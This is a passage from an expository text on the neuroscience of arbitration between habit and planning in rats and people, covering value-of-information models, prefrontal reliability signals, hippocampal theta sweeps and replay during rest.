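Knowing an action's exact value is useful only if it would change the choice. The action that now looks second best might turn out to be the best, or the favourite might turn out to be worse than the runner-up. The average gain over all these possibilities is the value of perfect information. The animal deliberates about an action when

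value of perfect information > average reward per second × seconds of deliberation

Suppose a rat's stored values are 0.7 for lever A and 0.5 for lever B, but B's true value is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Half the time, deliberation would reveal that B is better by 0.2, so deliberating gains the rat 0.1 units of reward on average. If deliberating takes half a second and the rat has been earning 0.1 units a second, it loses 0.05 units in that time, so it should deliberate. After more training, the possible values of B might narrow to between 0.45 and 0.55. B can no longer beat A, so deliberating gains nothing and the rat acts from habit. A rat earning 0.3 units a second would act from habit even at the start, because it would lose 0.15 units by deliberating for half a second.

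In the simulations, animals with 40 training trials cut their pressing to chance level as soon as the food was devalued. Animals with 240 trials, which had stopped deliberating around the hundredth, did not change at first. But the test delivers no food, so the average reward gradually fell, time spent deliberating meant giving up less reward, and the simulated animals began to deliberate again. The model therefore predicts that heavily trained animals will respond to devaluation after a delay.

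The model also predicts reaction times. In one experiment, volunteers learned when to touch a screen and when not to, and the rule later reversed. They were slower to begin moving while they were working out the rule, but the movement itself took no longer. The model reproduces these slow starts. It is less accurate when the number of options varies, because people's reaction times rise with the logarithm of that number, while the model's rise linearly. The model also wrongly assumes that the planner is always right, which implies that an animal facing a completely new task would stop to deliberate even though it had no knowledge to plan with.

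The two theories make different predictions about a rat choosing between two levers, one of which gives much better food. On the speed and accuracy theory, the rat should eventually press from habit, because no further information would change its choice. Under Daw and colleagues' rule, the rat should keep planning, because the rule compares the two systems' uncertainty about one action at a time, regardless of how much better one lever is than the other. In 2011, *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* described this prediction as untested.

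It also proposed an experiment on what happens when the planner becomes less certain. A rat first learns, with moderate training, to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. The experimenter puts it directly into that arm a few times, with the food missing or arriving at random, then starts it from the opposite end of the maze. Under the speed and accuracy rule, the rat should still plan and head for the same place, because the rule uses only stored values and the rat has made no turns that could alter them. Under Daw and colleagues' rule, the planner's new uncertainty could shift control to habit, and the rat would make its old turn and end up in the wrong arm.

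Planning takes effort as well as time. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, proposed that people weigh the time and effort planning takes in a particular task against the reward it brings. They compared the original two-step task, in which planners win no more than model-free learners, with a new version in which planners win more. The new version has two possible starting screens that lead to the same pair of second screens. A planner who wins after starting from one starting screen can use that knowledge when starting from the other, whereas a simple model-free learner has to learn about each separately.

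People planned more in the version where planning earned more reward, and they planned even more when the experimenters raised the rewards. In the original task, raising the rewards didn't change how much people planned. Neither of the other theories, in its simple form, predicts this pattern. Multiplying all the rewards by five multiplies both systems' variances by 25, provided the search noise grows in proportion, so the same system remains the more certain one. The speed and accuracy rule predicts more deliberation on high-stakes trials in both versions, because it is based on the assumption that planning gives the right answer. The volunteers seem to have had some idea of whether planning would help in their task. A full theory would have to explain how they learned this without planning so often that they no longer saved effort.

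### Reliability signals in the prefrontal cortex

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. To look for arbitration between habit and planning, researchers fit a model to a person's choices, use it to calculate how certain each system's estimates should be on every trial, and search for brain regions where the fMRI signal rises and falls with that certainty.

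Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, used a simpler measure than variance, called reliability, which avoids working out full probability distributions. Working those out could cancel the computation saved by acting from habit. In their model, the brain judges each system's reliability by tracking its recent errors. The habit system's errors are reward prediction errors, and the planner's are state prediction errors, which measure how unexpected the next situation was.

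A state prediction error is 1 minus the probability that the person had assigned to the screen that then appeared. If an action leads to one screen nine times in ten and the person knows it, the error is usually 0.1 and occasionally 0.9, an average of 0.18. If two screens are equally likely and the person knows it, the error is always 0.5, so the planner looks less reliable even though it has learned the odds perfectly. Under Daw and colleagues' definition, knowing the odds exactly leaves no uncertainty about them. The simpler measure doesn't separate ignorance of the odds from randomness in the outcomes, so the two theories make different predictions about a stable but unpredictable world.

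Lee and colleagues found signals that tracked the reliability of both systems in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, and in the frontopolar cortex, at its very front. They suggested that these regions shift control to planning by altering activity in the areas that hold model-free values.

*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) followed this up with a task that varied how hard planning was. Twenty-four adults took part, 22 of them in the scanner. On each trial they made two choices in a row to win a silver, red or blue token, and the cash value of each colour changed from trial to trial. Silver might be worth 6 cents, red 1 and blue 9, so a person who repeated whatever had paid before would often pursue the wrong colour. In some blocks, each action led to one place with probability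 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1, while in others the two were equally likely. The second choice had either two options or four.

People tended to plan more when there were four options, although the researchers had expected the extra options to overwhelm the planner and push people towards model-free control. They fell back on model-free control when there were four options and even odds. The increase in planning fits Daw and colleagues' explanation of the two-food experiments, in which more options leave the habit system short of data, better than it fits a theory in which people always plan less when planning is harder. Kim and colleagues compared more than a hundred versions of their arbitration model to find out how it should account for complexity. The scans again showed reliability signals in the inferior prefrontal cortex, and these varied with the complexity of the task.

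However, something other than reliability could also explain the behaviour in the unpredictable blocks. With 50-50 odds, even a perfect planner reaches the place it wants at most half the time, so planning is also less useful. A person weighing the effort of planning against its benefit would plan less there too.

Activity in a region could also follow reliability without affecting any choice, so an imaging signal doesn't show that the region controls the balance. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) provides some causal evidence about a nearby region. Disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, made people's choices more model-free. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. Participants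 may have needed this region to carry out a plan or to give planning control over their choices, and disrupting either function would produce the same shift towards model-free choices.

The habit and planning systems are hard to assign to separate brain regions. The review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* reports that imaging studies have found signals from both in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, namely state prediction errors from the planner and model-free action values from the habit system. The review places the combined value that guides behaviour in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low and near the midline.

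The region that appears to arbitrate between habit and planning may not be specific to planning either. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* reports an experiment on how people balance what they learn from others against what they learn for themselves. Activity related to that balance overlapped with the right prefrontal area that Lee and colleagues identified. The brain may have a general way of weighting sources of information that it also applies to habit and planning. This would fit the assembly hypothesis, though the region could also respond to both tasks because both are difficult.

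### Are there really two systems?

All these theories treat habit as a form of model-free learning. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues consider that link tenuous. A rat that merely repeats what it has often done in the same situation needs no stored values. Suppose the strength H of a habit starts at zero and changes each time the animal performs the action:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

The formula does not include reward, so with α at 0.1, twenty presses bring H to 0.88 whether they produced good pellets, bad pellets or nothing. Some other system has to get the rat pressing, but after that the habit leads to more presses, which strengthen it further.

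Ordinary devaluation tests cannot distinguish value-free habits from model-free learning. Delivering the spoiled pellets might, because this would lower a stored value but leave a value-free habit as strong as before. If habits are value-free, an animal's habits are not evidence that it has a valuation circuit, and an old habit system could not have supplied planning with values.

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, make a broader case against the two-system picture. They accept that the model-based and model-free algorithms are useful descriptions, but deny that either is a basic unit of the brain. To plan, an animal must identify a goal, search its world model for a route and act on the result. It can look habitual if any of these steps fails, so a drug that makes people "less model-based" might have impaired any of them. People who plan more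 in the two-step task also tend to respond more to devaluation, but researchers have found it much harder to show the expected link between model-free choices and habits.

The two algorithms also share parts. Both need a way to assign a value to a slice of apple and a rule for choosing based on such values. Collins and Cockburn add that an animal can learn its world model from state prediction errors, much as it learns stored values from reward prediction errors.

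An analysis that allows only for habit and planning can miss a third process, working memory. People use it when they remember the last trial and repeat a choice after a win but switch after a loss. The analysis will probably count those choices as model-free. Collins and Cockburn think that much of the fast learning people show in the laboratory comes from memory systems of this sort, and that dopamine-dependent learning is fairly slow. Researchers have separated the two kinds of learning by varying how many things volunteers had to remember at once.

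Arbitration can involve more than two systems. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, a review, builds on the uncertainty account with a "mixture of experts" framework, in which the brain monitors how reliable each system is. In a simple version with three systems, reliabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would be the weights on their value estimates. Such models are hard to test because adding systems nearly always improves the fit to a set of choices, and many combinations of systems can produce the same choices. Manipulating each system separately, as in the memory experiments, gives more convincing evidence than a better fit.

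### What arbitration implies for assembly

We would expect a brain to have both controllers if evolution added planning to existing habits, but we would also expect this of any brain with limited time and experience. Daw and colleagues argue that a brain has to use approximations because it cannot fully calculate the best action, and that planning and stored values are each more accurate in different conditions. Natural selection could then favour having both, whichever came first.

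Mugan and MacIver (2019), in *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments*, estimated how well a combination of habit and planning performs. Their simulated prey had to reach safety on a 15-by-15 grid while a predator about one and a half times as fast chased it. When there were very few or very many obstacles, habit did about as well as planning because the successful escape routes were all similar. With a moderate number of obstacles, habit did much worse than planning. Prey that planned only when moving from sheltered squares into well-connected, exposed ones acted from habit 75 to 85 per cent of the time, and their survival rate was only 9 per cent lower than that of prey that always planned.

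In this simulation, Mugan and MacIver had the habitual prey repeat action sequences that had worked for the planning prey. They note that real animals could acquire such sequences by trial and error or through evolution. Still, an efficient pair of controllers can arise with planning first and habit second, the reverse of the order people usually assume when they describe planning as a late addition.

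Lee and colleagues suggest that arbitration works by altering the model-free system. This would fit the usual order, in which a newer planning system overrides an older habit system. It would also fit a brain that had acquired both together, because habit is quick and always available and so would make a sensible default.

The assembly hypothesis concerns a link between prediction and valuation, so the parts that habit and planning share are more relevant to it than the boundary between them. Daw and colleagues discuss a case that might show this link. Animals will learn a new action to obtain a light or sound that used to come with food. A plan-until-habit learner could do this by predicting that the action will bring the light, then using the light's stored value. Animals can learn the new action even when the food itself has lost its value, which suggests that the light's value was stored.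 However, the habit system could manage this alone by treating the light's stored value as a reward for the new action. Daw and colleagues suggest disabling each system in turn to see whether the animals need both.

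## Looking ahead at a choice point: vicarious trial and error and theta sweeps

The best-known outward sign of deliberation in rats is vicarious trial and error (VTE), in which a rat pauses at a junction and looks back and forth. The psychologists Muenzinger and Tolman described it in the 1930s. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* recounts an experiment in which Tolman's rats chose between two doors that differed only in colour. The black door led to a reward and the white door led to an empty room. While the rats were learning this, they turned their heads from one door to the other. Tolman thought they were sampling the outcome of each choice without making it, which is why he considered the trial and error "vicarious".

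According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, Tolman distinguished three phases. A rat new to the task chooses at random and shows no VTE. As its choices improve, it often pauses and looks. Once it has improved as much as it can, the pauses stop, though they return if the experimenter changes the task. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* reports a similar decline within single sessions. The researchers scored each pass through a junction by how much the rat paused and turned its head, and the scores formed two clear clusters, one for passes with VTE and one for passes without. Rats showed more VTE on eight of the first ten laps than on laps after the fiftieth, but laps 10 to 50 showed no more VTE than those later laps.

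Theories of arbitration can explain why VTE fades, since a rat with precise stored values gains little from deliberating. But rats don't show VTE at the start of learning, which counts against the speed and accuracy theory, because it predicts deliberation even in a completely new task.

A rat has to see the doors to find out which one is black, so when it turns its head, it may simply be looking rather than consulting its memory. Researchers had to record from the brain during the pause to tell which it was doing.

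### Place cells that run ahead of the rat

Place cells sometimes fire when the rat is outside their usual location. Adam Johnson and David Redish found in 2007 that some of this firing, which can look like noise, was orderly at choice points. *On the use of cognitive maps*, Johnson's 2008 doctoral dissertation, describes the two tasks they used. The first was a maze with four T-junctions in a row and food on only one side in each session. Six rats ran it in 21 novel sessions. The second had a single T-junction, and a tone on the way to it signalled which arm would be rewarded. Two rats provided the data, over 15 sessions.

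Johnson and Redish decoded position from the rats' hippocampal cells. When a rat paused at a junction, the decoded position moved ahead of it into one arm and then the other. These excursions coincided with vicarious trial and error (VTE) and depended on the task and the rat's experience. The rat seemed to be mentally trying out each arm, as Tolman had supposed, and some cells that respond to reward are also active during VTE. But the excursions show only the predictive part of planning, not that the rat compared the values of the two arms.

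Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that rats can represent the options ahead without pausing. They analysed 1,756 hippocampal cells from 12 rats in a maze with a central stem and two side arms. After running out along the stem, a rat had to enter the side arm it had not visited last time to earn food. As the rats ran towards the junction, cells for the left arm often fired on one theta cycle and cells for the right arm on the next, in regular alternation. Each cycle lasts about 125 milliseconds, in which a rat running at 50 centimetres a second covers about 6 centimetres.

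If each cycle represented the left or right arm at random, one in eight runs of four cycles would alternate perfectly. Kay and colleagues therefore compared the data with versions with the order of the cycles shuffled. They found 141 periods of alternation lasting at least four cycles, more than in the shuffled data, and 93 of these also passed a separate test against shuffled data from the same recording session. Within a cycle, the cells tended to represent the rat's actual position first and then, in the second half, one of the arms.

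The alternation commonly occurred at high speed and without any head-turning, so VTE cannot be its cause. The alternation also did not reliably predict which arm the rat would enter. This doesn't rule out planning, because a planner has to represent the option it rejects as well as the one it takes. But if the rat is using these sequences to choose, the choice must show up somewhere else.

The prefrontal cortex is one candidate. Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021), in *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded from both regions while nine rats learned the same kind of task over eight sessions in a day. Prefrontal cells also fired in sequences within single theta cycles. Before the junction, hippocampal theta sequences represented the chosen and the rejected arm about equally often, while prefrontal theta sequences favoured the chosen arm and predicted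 the choice well above chance. About a tenth of the significant theta sequences occurred in both regions at the same time. In these pairs, the prefrontal sequence tended to represent the same arm as the hippocampal one only when that was the arm the rat would choose.

The hippocampus seems to supply the options and the prefrontal cortex to select one. However, the prefrontal sequences predicted the rat's choice equally well whether it was right or wrong, and Tang and colleagues think the rats may have picked their destination before they left the central food well. If so, the prefrontal sequences on the stem were maintaining a decision, and the hippocampus was still representing both arms after the rat had decided. Hippocampal firing averaged over longer windows did predict the choice while the rat was on the stem, so the hippocampus carried information about the destination even while its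 theta sequences alternated between the arms.

### Left and right by default

Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Left-right-alternating theta sweeps in the entorhinal-hippocampal spatial map*, found that the alternation continues even where there are no paths to compare, which is evidence against the idea that it is a comparison of two paths. In the study, published in *Nature* in 2025, 16 rats searched for scattered food on an open floor 1.5 metres square. Probes recorded between 384 and 1,559 cells per session in the entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum.

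Within a theta cycle, the decoded position swept outwards from the rat in a straight line, for 22 centimetres on average. Successive sweeps usually alternated between the left and right of the direction the head was pointing. The average angle was 24 degrees to either side, and close to 30 in the rats with the most recorded cells. Of all sets of three successive sweeps, 80 per cent alternated, compared with 61 per cent when the researchers shuffled the directions. They detected sweeps in about half of all theta cycles, but in 73 per cent for the three rats with more than a thousand recorded cells, so they probably missed many sweeps for lack of data.

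Place cells produced the same pattern about 19 milliseconds later. In the six rats with probes in both regions, hippocampal and entorhinal sweeps pointed to the same side in 71 per cent of the cycles where the researchers could detect both. Vollan and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus gets its sweeps from grid cells. The grid cells seem to get the direction of their sweeps from a group of cells, mostly in the parasubiculum, whose combined activity alternately represents directions to the left and right of where the head is facing, in step with the sweeps.

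Several features of these sweeps are hard to explain as deliberation. They ran past the walls into places the rat had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during REM sleep. An algorithm that covers as much of the surrounding space as possible would choose much the same directions, because consecutive sweeps to the same side would partly overlap. In an interview with Norwegian SciTech News (2025), Edvard Moser, who led the research with May-Britt Moser, compared the pattern to how some bats scan their surroundings by calling to the left and right in turn.

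The structure of the grid code may limit how far a sweep can go. Grid cells come in groups called modules, and within a module the pattern of activity repeats at a fixed spacing. If the spacing is 50 centimetres, a point 30 centimetres ahead of the rat produces the same activity in that module as a point 20 centimetres behind it. A sweep of more than half the spacing would therefore be ambiguous. The average sweep covered about a fifth of its module's spacing, and only 9 per cent of sweeps covered more than half of it.

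Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, asked whether this default scan could account for the alternation in mazes. They simulated a rat running through a T-shaped maze. For the first half of each theta cycle, the entorhinal signal stays at the rat's position. For the second half, which lasts 50 milliseconds, it moves away at 8 metres a second, 20 degrees to the left on one cycle and 20 degrees to the right on the next. The signal ignores the walls. Each place cell fires at a rate

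r = r_max × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the signal to the centre of the cell's place field, σ is 15 centimetres and the peak rate r_max is 20 spikes a second.

Suppose the simulated rat is 30 centimetres short of the junction. A 40-centimetre leftward sweep ends about 38 centimetres ahead of the rat and 14 centimetres to the left. That is 8 centimetres beyond the midline of the crossbar, where the maze has no floor. The cells that fire most are those with the closest place fields, which are in the left arm. The decoder can only return locations the rat has visited, so it reports a position about 14 centimetres into the left arm. On the next cycle it reports the same distance into the right arm. The scan contains no information about the reward, the choice or even the shape of the maze, yet the decoded positions make the rat appear to consider each arm in turn.

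The same researchers then analysed recordings Vollan's team had made of 287 hippocampal cells and 681 entorhinal and parasubicular cells in one rat. The maze was M-shaped, with an extra corner between the junction and the food on each side. At the junction, hippocampal sweeps alternated between the arms, as Kay and colleagues had found. Entorhinal cells tuned to the matching direction fired about 35 milliseconds before the hippocampal cells, or about 20 milliseconds when the analysis included cells that alternated less strongly.

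The alternation also appeared where the rat had nothing to decide. A rat returning from the left arm always had to turn into the central stem, but its sweeps still alternated between the stem and the right arm. At the outer corners, where there was only one way to go, they alternated between the corner and the arm beyond it. The results were similar at most corners, although the grouping of hippocampal cells was not statistically significant in one condition.

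This account may also explain an observation that seemed to favour planning. Kay and colleagues found that hippocampal cells skipped alternate cycles more often when a rat ran up the stem towards the junction than when it ran back down. They took this as a sign that an approaching choice brings on the alternation, but the difference could come from the layout of the maze. A rat running down the stem has a straight track ahead of it, and in Nakano and colleagues' simulation, left and right sweeps both decoded as simple forward movement when the junction was far away.

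The case against planning is incomplete. The recordings come from a single animal, and the simulation assumes that the entorhinal cortex drives the hippocampal sweeps. The researchers tested whether real sweeps are straight or bend round the corner into an arm. Straight sweeps should overshoot the arms when the rat is at the junction, so the cells for the arms should be most active shortly before it gets there. They were, but the test used 21 cells, and a two-sided version would have missed the usual threshold for significance. Some hippocampal activity is also difficult to explain as a scan of nearby space. Nakano and colleagues cite an experiment by Comrie and colleagues in which theta activity represented distant locations and changed with the rules and rewards of the task.

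They propose an F-shaped maze as a better test. Both arms leave the stem on the right, so a scan that goes left and right by default would not pick out one arm and then the other.

| Sweeps in the F-maze | Performance compared with the T-maze | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the two arms | Either | The task shapes the sweeps |
| Alternate between left and right | Worse | The scan is automatic, but rats normally use it to choose |
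| Alternate between left and right | As good | Rats do not need the sweeps to choose |

The middle row matters most for the assembly hypothesis. It describes a scan that runs whether or not the rat has a decision to make, but helps with decisions when the layout happens to suit it. A rat could use this automatic scan to choose even if nothing about the scan had evolved for choosing.

### Sweeps that follow a target

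In the summer of 2026, three teams reported that sweeps are not always automatic. Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons in the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum (*Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain’s navigation circuit*, *Science*, August 2026). As Mesa (2026) describes in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, rats either searched for crumbs in an open area or chased food dangling from a string. During the chase, the left-right pattern of sweeps narrowed and pointed towards the food, even when the rat could not reach it. When a rat lost track of the food, its sweeps turned towards the food before its body did.

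The preprint of this study, *Attention-like regulation of theta sweeps in the brain's spatial navigation circuit*, reports that the sweeps also reversed when the rats walked backwards. Ordinary head-direction cells stayed aligned with the head throughout, so the sweeps were not simply following the direction the rat faced. None of this required earlier spatial learning. Moser is inclined to call this behavior attention, but told Mesa that a full case would also require showing that the animal was not attending to something else.

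The rat could see the dangling food, so the chase could not show whether sweeps also point to places the rat remembers. Neil Burgess and colleagues tested this in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction*, with recordings from about a hundred place cells. Their "honeycomb" maze is made of small hexagonal platforms that the experimenters can raise or lower. Rats first explored it with all the platforms level and learned where the food was. The experimenters then raised some of the platforms, so a rat could still move around but often could not go the way it wanted. This separated three directions that usually coincide: where the head points, where the body moves and where the goal is. The sweeps were biased towards the goal whichever way the rat was facing or moving, even when the direct path was closed.

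The other team, which includes Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, compared random foraging for water with a task in which rats had to remember three water sources that moved between sessions. *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation* describes two types of sweep in the hippocampus. During random foraging, the sweeps alternated between left and right. In the memory task, the alternating sweeps continued, interspersed with sweeps towards the remembered goals. These goal-directed sweeps developed with learning, predicted the rat's upcoming path and were coordinated with prefrontal activity. The hippocampus also preferentially replayed them during sharp-wave ripples.

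These experiments show that theta sweeps are not always a fixed scan. The reinterpretation of the T-maze results still stands, though, because the alternation in those mazes looks like the default pattern. A simple pull towards the goal would not explain that alternation well. Nakano and colleagues point out that in the M-shaped maze the food is behind a rat running up the stem, so a sweep aimed straight at the food would go backwards.

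A goal-directed sweep also may not be planning. A sweep towards a remembered water source represents a place that the rat may already have chosen. In the honeycomb maze, the sweeps showed the direction of the goal, but not which sequence of open platforms led there. A rat could use such a signal the way the mice in the tower maze used the light, by preferring whichever available step took it closer. To do that, it would have to remember the goal and have some sense of direction, but it would not have to compare routes.

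Another difficulty is that the average sweep in the open field, at 22 centimetres, would fall well short of most rewards. To take those rewards into account, the rat would have to chain several sweeps together or add a stored value for the place where the sweep ended, as a plan-until-habit learner would. Moser told Mesa that he regards sweeps as a mechanism for planning over short distances, and that their connection to longer-range planning is an open question. Redish said the current theory is that goal-directed sweeps are some sort of planning signal.

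Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, offer a broader reading, in which the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, not only places the animal has been or is about to go. Sweeps into places a rat has never visited fit this reading. But a rat could use such representations in many ways, including to learn the layout of a room, and this reading doesn't specify which.

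### A scanner recruited for goals?

Theta sweeps are a plausible case of exaptation. The default sweeps require no goal, choice or memory of the place, and their alternating pattern is well suited to sampling the surroundings evenly. When something in those surroundings matters to the rat, the same entorhinal and parasubicular signals point towards it. An animal that already had these sweeps would have needed only a way to steer them, rather than a new mechanism, to look ahead towards food.

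The honeycomb study includes a model of how the steering could work. Burgess and colleagues added one input, a signal for the direction of the goal, to an existing model of theta sweeps. The enlarged model reproduced the goal-directed sweeps and predicted a related change in the timing of place-cell spikes within the theta cycle, which the researchers then found in their recordings. This resembles the linkage claim of the assembly hypothesis, because a predictive circuit gains a new ability when it receives a signal about what the animal wants. But the signal carries the goal's direction, not its value, so something outside the model must have determined which place was worth reaching.

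Mesa reports that researchers also do not yet know whether attention-like and goal-directed sweeps have different mechanisms or come from the same process with different targets. In the pursuit experiment, one set of entorhinal and parasubicular signals switched between scanning evenly and following a target. Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues propose an additional mechanism in the hippocampus, in which some cells encode the goal's direction relative to the rat and reduced local inhibition lets goal-directed sweeps form.

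None of the recordings shows which use evolved first. In adult rats, the circuit produces the alternating scan when nothing else is going on, but that doesn't mean the scan came first. Following a moving target takes no spatial learning either, and it would have been useful to any animal that hunted. The circuit could have evolved to aim at prey or food, and the alternating scan could be the pattern it settles into when it has no target. Or it may have done both from the beginning, as eyes can both search a scene and follow a moving object.

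Gould and Vrba's warning about inferring origin from present use applies to all these histories. A living species that had the alternating scan but could not steer it would favour the scanner-first account, particularly if its relatives outside the mammals were the same. Such comparisons will be hard because, as Kay and colleagues note, humans, other primates and bats appear to lack the continuous theta rhythm of rats. Researchers would have to look for sweeps without a regular rhythm to mark where each one begins.

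## Replay during rest: memory storage, value learning or planning

Theta sweeps occur mainly while a rat is moving. When it stops to eat or falls asleep, sharp-wave ripples occur instead, and many of them replay place-cell sequences. Replaying a path could help the animal remember it, learn how good it is, or decide whether to take it. Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) compares telling these functions apart to playing hide-and-seek with small children who always hide in the same places. A parent who thinks of the space behind the door may be remembering the last game or planning where to look next.

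### From sleep to waking

Researchers first found replay in sleeping rats. As *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* recounts, place cells that had fired in sequence during a run through a maze fired in a similar order during later sleep, but the sequence took tens to hundreds of milliseconds instead of seconds. Early theories held that the brain was rehearsing the day's experience to store it.

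Replay in waking animals complicated this picture. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when rats paused after running along a track, their place cells fired in reverse order, from the end of the run back to its start. A year later Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki found that about 95 per cent of the forward sequences they recorded on a track came before a run, and about 85 per cent of the reverse sequences came after one. Forward replay therefore seemed to preview the coming run, and reverse replay to review the one just finished.

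Rats sometimes replay paths they have never taken. In 2010, Anoopum Gupta and colleagues found replay of such shortcuts between familiar places. Rats that have experienced two adjoining parts of a maze separately can also replay a single path through both. Replay must therefore draw on some knowledge of how places connect, not just on memories of past runs. Such knowledge would be useful for planning, but also for merely refining an internal map. These findings are distinct from the disputed reports of preplay, in which sequences appear before any experience of a place.

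### Paths to a remembered goal

The best-known evidence for planning comes from *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013). Four rats searched a square arena two metres across with 36 wells in the floor. On each trial, a rat first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more at a "home" well, which stayed in the same place all day and moved the next day. For the first 19 trials the unpredictable wells never repeated, so every trip home was a new combination of start and end. The rats took shorter paths to the home well than to the others, so they evidently remembered where it was.

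Pfeiffer and Foster recorded up to 250 cells at once and decoded 2,028 sequences that formed smooth paths across the floor. A sequence lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. When the rat was away from home, its sequences tended to start where it was and ended at home much more often than anywhere else. Fewer sequences ended at places where the rats spent more time than they did at home, so familiarity does not explain this pattern.

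The sequences also ran closer to the path the rat was about to take than to the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. This was also true when the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, and the home well then appeared less in the sequences. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the sequences were not simply tracking whatever was in front of them.

This is good evidence that replay can represent a future route. It is weaker evidence of planning, which requires comparing candidate routes. A rat that had already decided to go home might produce the same sequences while it recalled the way there.

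### Old goals and neglected places

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, trained four rats in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward at any time. On each trial, a rat collected a little food at a home port, held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chose an arm. Once it found the rewarded arm, it could return there for 4 to 15 rewards before the goal moved without warning and it had to search again. The enforced wait gave the rats time to plan, and the eight arms let the researchers distinguish the arm a rat would choose next from the one it had just visited and from earlier goals.

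The rats' replay did not consistently favour the arm they visited next. While they searched for a new goal, about a fifth of the arm replays before a choice were of the previous goal, compared with an eighth expected by chance. In the main comparison, only two of the four rats replayed the next arm more often than chance, and only slightly. All four replayed the arm they had just left less often than chance. The pattern was much the same when the rats were reliably returning to a known goal.

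Replay might still predict rats' choices on single trials, which would suggest planning. If rats needed to replay an arm to choose it, they should have replayed the correct arm less before making a mistake. Two rats showed no difference between correct choices and errors in how often they replayed the arm they were about to enter, and the other two replayed it more before errors. A statistical model that used replay counts to classify trials as correct or incorrect performed at or near chance. Replaying the old goal made a visit there neither more nor less likely, so it did not serve as a warning either.

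The rats also lost their preference for an old goal within a few trials but kept replaying it more than other arms for at least two further rounds of searching and returning. Among arms that had never given a reward during the session, they replayed those they had not visited for about five trials more often than those they had visited in the last one or two. Every rat showed this tendency, though it explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in replay. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay maintains memories of places that have mattered or that the animal risks forgetting.

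### Can the tasks explain the disagreement?

Gillespie and colleagues think their explanation also covers the open arena. In the eight-arm maze, rats consistently replayed the current goal more than expected only after they had collected at least five rewards there. Pfeiffer and Foster's home well gave a reward on every trial of the day, so it reached five rewards early. On this reading, the sequences ran to the home well because the rats had often been rewarded there. The test on the first 19 trials does not rule this out, because it used new journeys to a familiar goal. Gillespie and colleagues add that a bias against replaying the path just taken could explain why sequences matched the rats' future paths better than their past ones.

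Other results from the arena are harder to explain this way. Reward history doesn't obviously explain why the sequences matched the rat's path when it was about to go somewhere other than home. If rats seldom double back, sequences that avoid the recent path would match the next one more often, but it isn't clear that this effect would be large enough. The sequences also shifted successfully to the new home on the second day, whereas in the eight-arm maze they kept going to old goals for a while. The night between sessions may explain that difference.

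The two tasks may also have required different kinds of planning. A rat in the arena had to work out a new route on nearly every trip home, while a rat in the eight-arm maze had practised all the routes for weeks and only had to remember which arm had the reward. If replay helps to find routes but not to choose goals, it would predict behaviour in the arena but not in the maze. Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether such sequences could find the best path around barriers, which would be a more demanding test.

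Results from other experiments on rats are also mixed. According to *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, Singer and colleagues found that once rats chose correctly more than 85 per cent of the time in a two-choice maze, forward replay just before the choice was more likely to follow the correct path than the wrong one. Shin, Tang and Jadhav did not find that hippocampal replay alone predicted the rat's path, but in well-trained rats, prefrontal activity was more closely coordinated with replay of the path the rat was about to take.

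Studies of punishment also disagree. One group found that before rats avoided a place where they had received shocks, they replayed the path to it. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports that nearly all replay occurred at a reward site between trials and favoured neither the safe arms nor the shock arms. One rat in that study twice replayed a shock arm and then the safe one, as it might if it were deliberating, but those were only four sequences. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) found support in the literature for replay having a role in both maintaining memories and making decisions.

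### Learning values while at rest

Replay during rest could improve later choices. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, a method in which an artificial agent learns from both real and imagined experience. As it acts, the agent updates its stored values by the ordinary model-free rule and also learns a world model. During rest, it applies the same rule to remembered or simulated steps drawn from the model. Antonov and Dayan (2025) point out in *Exploring replay* that this lets the agent do the slow computation offline and then act quickly on its stored values.

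A resting animal cannot replay everything, so it matters which steps it chooses. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that the most useful step comes first, and that its usefulness is the product of two quantities:

priority = gain × need

gain = Σ π_new(a) Q_new(a) − Σ π_old(a) Q_new(a)

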